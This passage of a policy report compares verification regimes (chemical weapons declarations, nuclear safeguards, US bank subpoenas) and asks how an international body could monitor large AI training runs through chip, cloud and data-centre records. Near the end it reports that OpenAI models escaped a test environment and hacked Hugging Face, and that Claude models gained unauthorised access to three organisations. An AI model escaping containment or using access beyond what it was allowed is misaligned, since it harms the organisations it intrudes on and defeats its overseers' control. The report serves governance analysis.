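The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member countries. It bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals that go into them also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which was used as a choking gas in the First World War, is also used to make common plastics. Article VI therefore lets companies make such chemicals for peaceful purposes, but requires governments to declare the plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body in The Hague.

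The Convention sorts the chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. It also covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, because their owners could convert some of the equipment to make weapons.

| Group | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that triggers routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Over 100 grams at a medical or research laboratory | Any declared facility |
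| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Over 1 tonne for most chemicals | Over 10 tonnes for most chemicals |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | Over 200 tonnes in total, or over 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

The duty covers plants that produce, process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals, but only plants that produce Schedule 3 chemicals. A cosmetics factory that buys 50 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, has no plant to declare, although its supplier does. These limits keep the paperwork manageable but leave gaps. A company that made 25 tonnes of phosgene at each of three sites would not have to declare any of them.

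Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member government to extend the treaty's ban to people and companies on its territory, with criminal penalties. Each must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. The OPCW tracks progress in yearly reports such as *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Some members, particularly those with little chemical industry, still have incomplete laws.

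The United Kingdom's national authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and handles declarations, inspections and licences, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The Act lets the government demand information from companies and makes it an offence to refuse without a reasonable excuse.

Suppose a British plant made 40 tonnes of phosgene in 2025. Early in 2026 it would report the amount to the national authority, which would check the report, combine it with those from other plants and send the national declaration to the OPCW by 31 March. The plant would be on the OPCW's list but exempt from routine inspection, though inspectors could choose to visit it if it had made 250 tonnes.

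The plant never has to report directly to the OPCW. If it sends British officials nothing, they can chase and prosecute it, but the OPCW may not know that the plant exists. The OPCW keeps most plant-level data confidential and publishes little beyond totals and filing dates, which addresses some of the trade-secret worries that make companies wary of a panel's letters.

### How many declarations arrive on time

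By 31 March 2026, 101 governments had filed declarations about activities in 2024, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Eleven reported that they had nothing to declare. Of the 101, 76 met the deadline of 31 March 2025. Another 12 filed within the next month, including Belgium, Iraq and Latvia, which were one day late. Kuwait filed almost a year late.

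So 75% of the 101 filed on time and 87% filed within a month of the deadline, whereas governments answered only 40% of the letters that the Libya and Yemen panels counted. This comparison overstates the Convention's advantage, because governments know every year what information the form requires and when it is due, while a panel may write without warning about an embarrassing shipment. The 101 also exclude any government that should have filed but never did. Even so, the gap is large, and the fixed date and standard form probably explain part of it.

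The next round was slightly worse, with only 72 governments filing their declarations for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026. Another 24 that had reported relevant activities for 2024, including Iran and Singapore, missed it. Singapore, Ireland and Nigeria had warned the OPCW of difficulties, as its Executive Council asks governments to do. Singapore had been only four days late the year before.

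Governments were more punctual in declaring their plans. Of the 41 that had declared their expected activities at Schedule 2 and 3 plants in 2026, 39 met the deadline of 1 November 2025. Türkiye was three days late and Belgium four. Most of the 41 have a sizeable chemical industry, so their national authorities probably have more staff and experience.

The OPCW cannot fine a government for filing a declaration late, but it publishes the filing dates, so other members can see who was late and raise the matter. A government that files on time may still have left several plants out of its declaration, which the dates would not show.

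### Testing the declarations

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and governments had declared roughly 5,000 sites. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every twenty years. Inspection is much more likely at Schedule 1 and 2 sites, and less likely at ordinary chemical plants in countries that have many such plants.

The Convention limits how many inspections a country must accept each year at Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants. The maximum is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites in those groups, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 sites could receive five inspections, so each site would have at most a one-in-eight chance of being inspected that year. A country with 1,000 sites would reach the limit of 20, and the chance would fall to at most one in fifty.

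Inspectors give at least five days' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 plant and normally stay for one day. They check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can see the company's records only if they and the host government agree that it would help. Schedule 2 plants get two days' notice, and the visit can last up to four days. A company therefore has time to clean up before inspectors arrive, although it would struggle to hide a production line in two days.

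The OPCW can also compare countries' trade figures, because exporting and importing countries both declare yearly totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. If one country declares 500 tonnes exported to a neighbour and the neighbour declares 380 tonnes imported, the OPCW can ask about the 120-tonne difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as a cargo still at sea on 31 December or a customs office that used a different code. Mismatches have been common, so a single one is weak evidence of diversion. The totals also cover a whole year, so they do not show which shipment caused the difference.

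Routine inspectors only visit sites that a government has declared. To have any other site inspected, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's territory, which the accused government has no right to refuse. No government is known to have used this power, probably in part because a failed search would embarrass the government that demanded it.

### Accounting for nuclear material

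Nuclear safeguards require much more detail from far fewer facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their nuclear material. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements on 30 June 2025.

Each facility keeps a ledger of its uranium and plutonium and reports every change to a national authority. The national authority passes the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. Usually once a year, the operator also measures everything it holds and compares the result with the ledger:

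Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and ends with 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That could be theft or measurement error. A 3 kg gap needs an explanation if the plant's measurements are normally accurate to within 1 kg, but it shows very little if they are only accurate to within 5 kg.

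Measurement error limits what accounting can detect at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 800 kg a year, a 1% error is 8 kg. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and their own measurements, so that they don't depend entirely on the operator's figures.

When nuclear material crosses a border, both countries report it to the IAEA. If the sender records 50 kg and the receiver 48 kg, the IAEA can see the discrepancy without a tip-off. A smuggler would have to falsify both countries' records or keep the shipment out of both.

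### Matching an export with an import

Accounting covers only the material a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret uranium enrichment programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement for countries. It widened the IAEA's access to information and sites, including undeclared ones, and its authority to investigate inconsistencies, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains.

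Article 2 of the Protocol extends reporting beyond nuclear material to the equipment for making and using it. A government must describe the scale of operations at every location where any of fifteen listed activities takes place, such as making rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Most of these locations are ordinary workshops and factories with no nuclear material on site. The government must also report exports of listed equipment.

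Suppose a company in country A sells four reactor coolant pumps to a power station in country B, and the Protocol is in force in both countries.

1. Country A reports the sale within 60 days of the end of the quarter. It has to give the type and number of pumps, the export date and the place where the buyer intends to use them.
2. The IAEA can ask country B to confirm the report.
3. Country B has 60 days to reply, and will probably have to ask the power station.

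If B confirms only three pumps, the IAEA can ask both governments to explain the difference and can request access to the power station. The check can be slow, since A's report on a pump exported on 1 January might not arrive until 30 May, and B's confirmation might not arrive until the end of July. But the IAEA starts out knowing the item, the buyer's country and the place of use, while a sanctions panel may need several rounds of letters to learn them.

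Country B has to report its equipment imports only if the IAEA asks, so the system depends on A's report. If the company exports the pumps without a licence and A's officials don't notice, the IAEA has no export report to check. A country without the Protocol does not have this duty to confirm imports. In June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no Protocol in force.

The list also leaves out most goods with non-nuclear uses, such as ordinary computer-controlled lathes and the pressure transducers that the North Korea panel asked China about. Adding them would mean covering thousands of harmless sales, but these goods are also the easiest for smugglers to buy.

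Even with complete reporting, the IAEA takes time to reach a verdict. In 2024, 137 countries had both the Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a repost of the agency's own account. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities.

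### The three Chinese banks

In 2017 US prosecutors were investigating Mingzheng International Trading, a Hong Kong company they believed was laundering money for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. Mingzheng had made over $100 million in dollar payments in about three years, and three banks in China held its account records. The court papers don't name the banks, but the details match Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge holds three Chinese banks in contempt*.

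Under an agreement signed in 2000, the United States and China already had a binding duty to help with each other's criminal cases, including by supplying records, as far as their own laws permitted. US officials told the court that they had asked China for bank records 50 times in about ten years. They said 35 of the requests produced no relevant records and most of the other answers were late or inadequate. This is one side's account, and the officials admitted that some replies had satisfied them. But it shows that a treaty duty can work not much better than a panel's letters if the government receiving the request has little interest in helping.

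In December 2017 the prosecutors instead served subpoenas, legal demands for evidence, on the three banks. Two had US branches and received subpoenas from a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges. The third had no US branch but held a correspondent account with a bank in New York. Its subpoena was issued under the Patriot Act of 2001, which covers records kept abroad if they relate to such an account.

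On 18 March 2019 Judge Beryl Howell ordered the banks to comply. All three missed the 28 March deadline, and on 10 April she held them in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 a day for each bank, or about $18 million a year. Howell (2019) reasoned in *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations* that a small fine would not influence banks worth billions. She also warned that the fine could rise.

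Howell suspended the fines during an expedited appeal, but refused one bank's request to suspend them until it had exhausted all its appeals. Contempt fines have to stop when the grand jury's term ends, so with that longer suspension the bank could have avoided them by waiting. Nobody can stop a company from outlasting a panel with a one-year mandate in much the same way.

The appeals court upheld the orders on 30 July 2019. Tatel (2019) explained in *In re: Sealed Case* that two of the banks had accepted the authority of US courts over banking investigations when they opened their branches. The third chose to keep correspondent accounts in the United States, and it did not argue that its ties to the country as a whole were too weak.

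Chinese law was the harder question, because the US government conceded that the banks would break it by handing over the records. China's justice ministry had promised to deal promptly with a formal request, and the US government could not name a case in which the ministry had broken such a promise. The judges nevertheless accepted that a request would probably fail. They also accepted that the inquiry into North Korea's nuclear funding was unusually important and that China was unlikely to severely punish banks it partly owned, though Tatel called the decision "a hard call".

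The fines were due to start on the Friday after the court unsealed its opinion, according to BloombergQuint's *Chinese Banks Probed Over Aid to North Korea's Nuclear Arms*. The prosecutors did get records. *The Long Arm of U.S. Law* (Faruqui, Liu and Moustafa, 2021) reports that information from those records led to charges against officials of the Foreign Trade Bank and Mingzheng's agents over $2.5 billion in transactions. Liu had authorised the Patriot Act subpoena and Faruqui had argued the case in court, so they are well informed but not neutral. The paper does not give the amount the banks paid in fines, if any.

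### Why the court succeeded

The court had a statute that covered the records, authority over the banks, and a penalty large enough to matter to them, and a panel has none of these. The banks also faced a worse threat than the fines. The US government can order American banks to close the correspondent accounts of a foreign bank that defies a Patriot Act subpoena, and without those accounts a bank would struggle to make payments in dollars. Under a law passed in January 2021, an American bank that keeps such an account open can face a fine of up to $25,000 a day, according to Cohen, Massey and colleagues.

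Under the same law, if a foreign bank has a US correspondent account, US officials can demand records of any account at that bank, not just records related to the correspondent account. The bank cannot rely on a conflict with foreign law as its only defence.

This power has serious limits as a model for an international body. It works because banks need dollars, so few other governments could copy it, and a shell company with no US business could ignore it. The appeal ruling came nineteen months after the subpoenas, while the Yemen panel had nineteen weeks for its letters in 2025. The power is also rarely used, and Faruqui and colleagues knew of only one other Patriot Act subpoena of this kind in almost twenty years.

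China responded in January 2021 by creating a procedure for forbidding its companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. If several large countries did this, a bank might have to choose which government to disobey. A treaty that both governments had accepted could avoid the conflict if both were willing to carry it out.

The banks could, however, challenge the demand in court and appeal, which a company named by a panel cannot do.

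| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards | US subpoenas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Governments, and companies through national law | Governments, and operators and equipment makers through national law | The bank that receives the subpoena |
| Who sees the data | The national authority and the OPCW, with some sharing among members | The national authority and the IAEA | US investigators, and the public if the records come up in open court |
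| How others check it | Inspections and comparisons of trade totals | Measurements, seals, cameras, samples and matched reports | Comparison with payment records from US banks |
| What follows a company's failure | Penalties under national law | Penalties under national law | Daily fines and possible loss of US accounts |
| What follows a government's failure | Publicity, loss of rights in the OPCW or referral to the UN | A finding by the IAEA's board and possible referral to the Security Council | No direct penalty, but investigators can go around it |

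Both treaties rely on a government to discipline its own companies, which doesn't work when the government has something to hide. That leaves only diplomatic penalties, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto the strongest of them.

### When a declaration is false

In its first nuclear declaration, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Its records might have been consistent with one another, but the mix of isotopes in samples taken by IAEA inspectors showed that it had separated plutonium on several occasions. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they could not find out how much plutonium was missing.

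In Iran, the lead came from another government. Israel publicly identified a warehouse near Tehran in 2018, and samples the IAEA took there in 2019 contained particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. The matter was still unresolved when the agency's board requested the full assessment published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Iran's duty to accept inspections remained binding after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. But in February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency stopped all inspections in the country that month because of the fighting. By June it had resumed only one, at the Bushehr power station, the agency's head said (IAEA, 2026).

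Syria is the clearest case of a false declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and had to declare its whole weapons programme, a duty separate from the yearly declarations about industry. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its staff soon found that samples, interviews and documents did not match Syria's account.

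Since 2014 the OPCW has identified 26 issues with Syria's declarations, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Only seven had been settled by March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not correct its declarations.

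The inquiry sped up only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. From March 2025 the OPCW visited 20 locations, some more than once, and collected about 6,000 documents. The new authorities then handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Experts from the old weapons programme agreed to interviews, and samples from one undeclared site contained a chemical warfare agent. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, so the OPCW still had most of them to visit.

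In August 2025 some of these experts told the OPCW that a military base near Aleppo held 75 undeclared cylinders, which might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to keep them in place, but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When its team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The next day, Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the team found parts that may have come from them. If Assad's government had declared the cylinders in 2013, inspectors could have counted them and watched their destruction.

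## What do chip vendors, data-centre operators and cloud providers know, and whom must they tell?

Chip vendors, data-centre operators and cloud providers each hold some of the facts needed to identify a large AI training run. As of early December 2026, none has a legal duty to give those facts to an international body. Their duties to governments mostly concern exports. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has one of the strongest powers to demand answers about AI, but that power covers companies that develop AI models, not their suppliers.

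### Measuring a training run

Developers train large AI models on thousands of AI chips, processors built for the calculations used to train and run such models. The chips work together for weeks or months. Several laws use training compute, the total number of calculations, to decide which models need closer attention. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate it. The first uses facts about the hardware:

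Training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed used × running time

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for a 90-day training run. Each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second, and the run uses 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is roughly 6 × 10^25 calculations. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risks, but below the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

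The second method uses facts about the model, and a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. Usually only the developer knows both numbers, so an outside body that didn't want to rely on the developer would need the hardware method and the suppliers' records.

| Firm | Records it holds | Question it could answer | What it cannot see |
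|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Models, serial numbers, first buyers, warranty claims | How many chips of this type exist, and who bought them first? | Most resales |
| Foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) | Orders, output, the designer's identity | How many chips did this designer order? | Who uses the finished chips |
| Data-centre operator | Tenants, electricity use, sometimes the installed chips | Is there enough equipment here for a large run? | What the tenants compute |
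| Cloud provider | Customers, payments, cluster sizes, running times | Who used this many chips, and for how long? | The purpose of the work, or a customer hiding behind another |

### What the records can miss

Chip designers often sell to server makers or distributors, so the designers' sales records may not show which data centres receive the chips. Designers can learn more from repairs and software support, much as Pacific Aerospace learned from an email about spare parts that its aircraft was in North Korea.

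A single buyer, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for chips from Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer. Some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The suspected breaches are under investigation and have not been established. Nvidia's sales records would show what it sold to Megaspeed, but investigators would also have to find the chips to establish whether any went to China.

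ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's stated destination with its true location. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in this argument, but exporters do lack a way to make this comparison.

A foundry can also be misled about its customer. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip matching one of Sophgo's orders turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC had a record of the order but apparently didn't know where the chips would end up.

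What a data-centre operator knows depends on its business. Some own the chips in their buildings. Others rent space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, and may know only the tenant's name and electricity use. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the 20,000 chips in the example would draw about 30 megawatts. But 15,000 newer chips using 2 kilowatts each would draw the same amount. The meter reading also doesn't prove that the tenant is training a model, because answering users' questions takes a lot of power too.

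Cloud providers probably have the most useful records, because they bill customers by chip type and hours used. In the example, a provider could supply the number of chips, their top speed and the running time. Those figures leave out what share of the top speed the run used, but even at full speed it could not have exceeded about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

A developer could make each record look harmless by splitting the run among accounts under different names. With ten accounts, each would show about 6 × 10^24 calculations, below the EU's threshold. A single provider might notice ten new customers whose machines constantly exchange data. Using ten separate providers would make the connection harder to see, but spreading the work across distant sites makes training slower and more complicated.

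Some AI developers supply their own computing power. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power and trains its own models. If a monitoring body doubted Google's account of a training run, it would have no separate cloud provider's records to check it against. The body would have to look for outside evidence from the companies that make the chips or supply the electricity.

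### How many firms would a body have to ask?

A monitoring body could cover most of the AI chip supply by writing to fewer than ten companies. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei supplied much of the rest. Production is even more concentrated. TSMC makes the leading chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and it earned about 70% of all contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

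China is the main exception. Huawei's recent AI chips come largely from SMIC, a Chinese foundry, so TSMC's records would not show how many exist. A body that asked only Nvidia and TSMC could miss much of China's domestic supply.

Cloud computing is also concentrated, though less so. Amazon had 29% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. These figures cover all cloud services, including ordinary websites and databases, so they may understate the importance of firms that specialise in renting AI chips, such as CoreWeave.

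The list of data centres would be the longest. Synergy counted more than 1,100 large ones run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024, and many smaller operators also rent out space. But only a small share of data centres could house 20,000 AI chips, and the largest companies run many sites each. A monitoring body could start with a power threshold, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with tonnes of chemicals, though that would leave the same kind of gap, since several smaller sites used together could each fall below the threshold.

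Judging by these numbers, an AI monitoring body would find the right firms more easily than a sanctions panel does, because a panel may not know which forwarder or ship to ask about until another company answers. But a few firms in the AI supply chain could hide most of the market by refusing to answer.

### Which reporting duties are in force

The main duties in force in early December 2026 split the information among several governments, and many of these duties apply to AI developers rather than suppliers.

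| Rule | Who must supply information | What they supply | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | Exporters of advanced chips | Buyer, destination and intended use | US Commerce Department |
| US foundry rule | Foundries and chip packagers | Information about certain chip designers | US Commerce Department |
| EU data-centre energy rules | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing load | Yearly energy and water use | National governments and an EU database |
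| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Technical documents on request, and notice of the most advanced models | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Serious safety incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | State emergency office |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Providers of public AI services | Explanations of training data and algorithms during inspections | Chinese regulators |

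None of these rules requires a cloud provider to routinely report who rented a large cluster and for how long. The EU's energy rules cover data centres directly, but they don't require them to report the number of AI chips or the names of tenants.

### US rules on chips

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, to export an advanced AI chip from the United States to a restricted country or buyer. BIS therefore learns who the first foreign buyer is and the declared use. A sale to a data centre inside the United States needs no export licence, so BIS has no equivalent record of many of the largest clusters.

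In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to chips that foreign customers use remotely. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around a ban on shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

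Suppose a data centre in a third country orders 5,000 chips and plans to rent most of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. Before November, an exporter might have looked mainly at the data centre's location and owner. Now it must also consider the tenant and the tenant's parent. The rule, as Johnson quoted it, requires data centres, foundries and exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers". This should lead data centres to collect better information about their customers. But due diligence doesn't require them to report every customer, so most of the information would stay in their files until BIS asked for it.

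The licence requirement also depends partly on what the exporter knows. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), it applies when an exporter or another covered party knows that the chips will support such customers. A tenant could get past a careful check by hiding its parent company, and an exporter that failed to check properly might say that it didn't know.

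The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It exempts some sales to customers with US headquarters, but the exporter must report them. Those reports could be especially useful because the government needs a record of legitimate sales to work out which chips are missing.

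Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has separately required foundries to presume that certain advanced chips fall under export controls unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 rule left foundries and packagers fewer ways to show this when the designer isn't on an approved list. It is less clear how firmly BIS enforces these checks. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that in August 2026 a member of Congress was still calling on the government to make chipmakers examine their customers properly.

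BIS can also require companies to provide information before they can sell to a market. Since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed some chip exports to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie reported that applicants need third-party testing in the United States and safeguards covering their customers and remote users. A company that withholds this information can lose the sale, which may penalise it faster than a fine would.

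### Can the chips report where they are?

As of mid-November 2026, US law imposed no general duty to track exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would create one. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the proposal was under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

The bill would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could include inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would also require export licence holders to notify the government. Earlier versions of the bill tied such notices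 to evidence that someone had moved, diverted or tampered with a chip.

A server at a known place could check a chip's location by sending a challenge that only the real chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that is supposed to be there could not reply that quickly from Beijing. But the check might not distinguish Singapore from Malaysia, and network congestion could delay the reply even if the chip has not been smuggled.

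The industry disagrees about whether the tracking requirements are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, Newsroom America reported.

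Rehman raised a more basic problem with the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It lists "periodic" inspections as one option, which might give an owner time to move chips or borrow replacements before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the concern seems fair. Random inspections would address it, and the Commerce Department could probably require them without a change to the bill.

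### The US proposals of 2024

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed two rules that would have filled much of the gap on cloud services and training runs. The first, in January, would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to make similar identity checks on their customers.

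The second, in September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from companies in the United States that planned a training run above 10^26 calculations. It would also have covered anyone who owned, or planned to acquire, a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 calculations a second. If each chip performs 10^15 calculations a second, that is about 100,000 chips. Running at 40% of its top speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 calculations in about 29 days.

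The department did not finish either rule before President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirements. Neither proposal appears to have become law since. The November 2026 rule addresses some of the same concerns about cloud customers, but through export licences. The US government would not learn from it that an American developer was training a model on American chips at home.

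### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and send the emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by these larger developers.

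SB 53 doesn't require Nvidia to report chip sales or Amazon to report cloud customers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to check customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's law on large developers, the RAISE Act, was due to take effect in January 2027.

China's interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. These duties give Chinese regulators broad access to information about public-facing services, but the measures exempt organisations that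 develop AI without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore train a powerful model for internal use without taking on these duties, although other Chinese laws may apply.

### The EU's power to demand answers

The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes a much stronger power to request information than a sanctions panel has. The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, for its technical documents or anything else needed to check compliance with the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The provider "shall supply the information requested" and remains responsible for the answer even if a lawyer sends it.

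The European Commission can fine a provider that deliberately or negligently ignores a request, or gives a false or incomplete answer, up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to the Commission's *Article 101* page, the provider gets a chance to respond before the Commission decides, and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

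Some of the information should exist before the Commission asks for it. Providers must record the computing power used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy use, according to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission says they must also alert it once they realise a model under development will be among the most advanced. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after these duties first applied.

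Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's evaluators can look beyond documents and may request access to a model's source code, its weights (the values learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. The Commission may also interview company staff during investigations. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to its AI Office. Even before August, about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By comparison, the UN panel on Yemen had four experts.

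These powers have a large gap on the supply side, because Article 91 applies only to model providers. The Commission could ask Amazon or Nvidia about models they develop, but it could not use Article 91 to obtain Amazon's list of cloud customers or Nvidia's chip sales records. If a developer gave a false figure for training compute, the Commission would need another source to detect it.

### What the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI

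The first large test of these powers followed two incidents in summer 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. According to officials cited by Euronext, both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public.

By 26 August the Commission had sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models.

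OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests to AI companies concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

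The Commission also wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Both companies replied, and a spokesperson said in early December that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The replies are not public, so it is unclear whether either company answered every question. The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January.

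Two replies are encouraging, but they don't show that the companies answered because of the threat of a fine, since both had already shared some information without it. The clearer benefit is that the Commission could reject the voluntary documents and demand more. By contrast, when Miniso answered the North Korea panel's first letter but ignored the second, the panel could only report that it had received no reply.

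Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can use the Act here, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest while developers train and test models before release, which is when a monitoring body would most want information.

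### What companies have promised voluntarily

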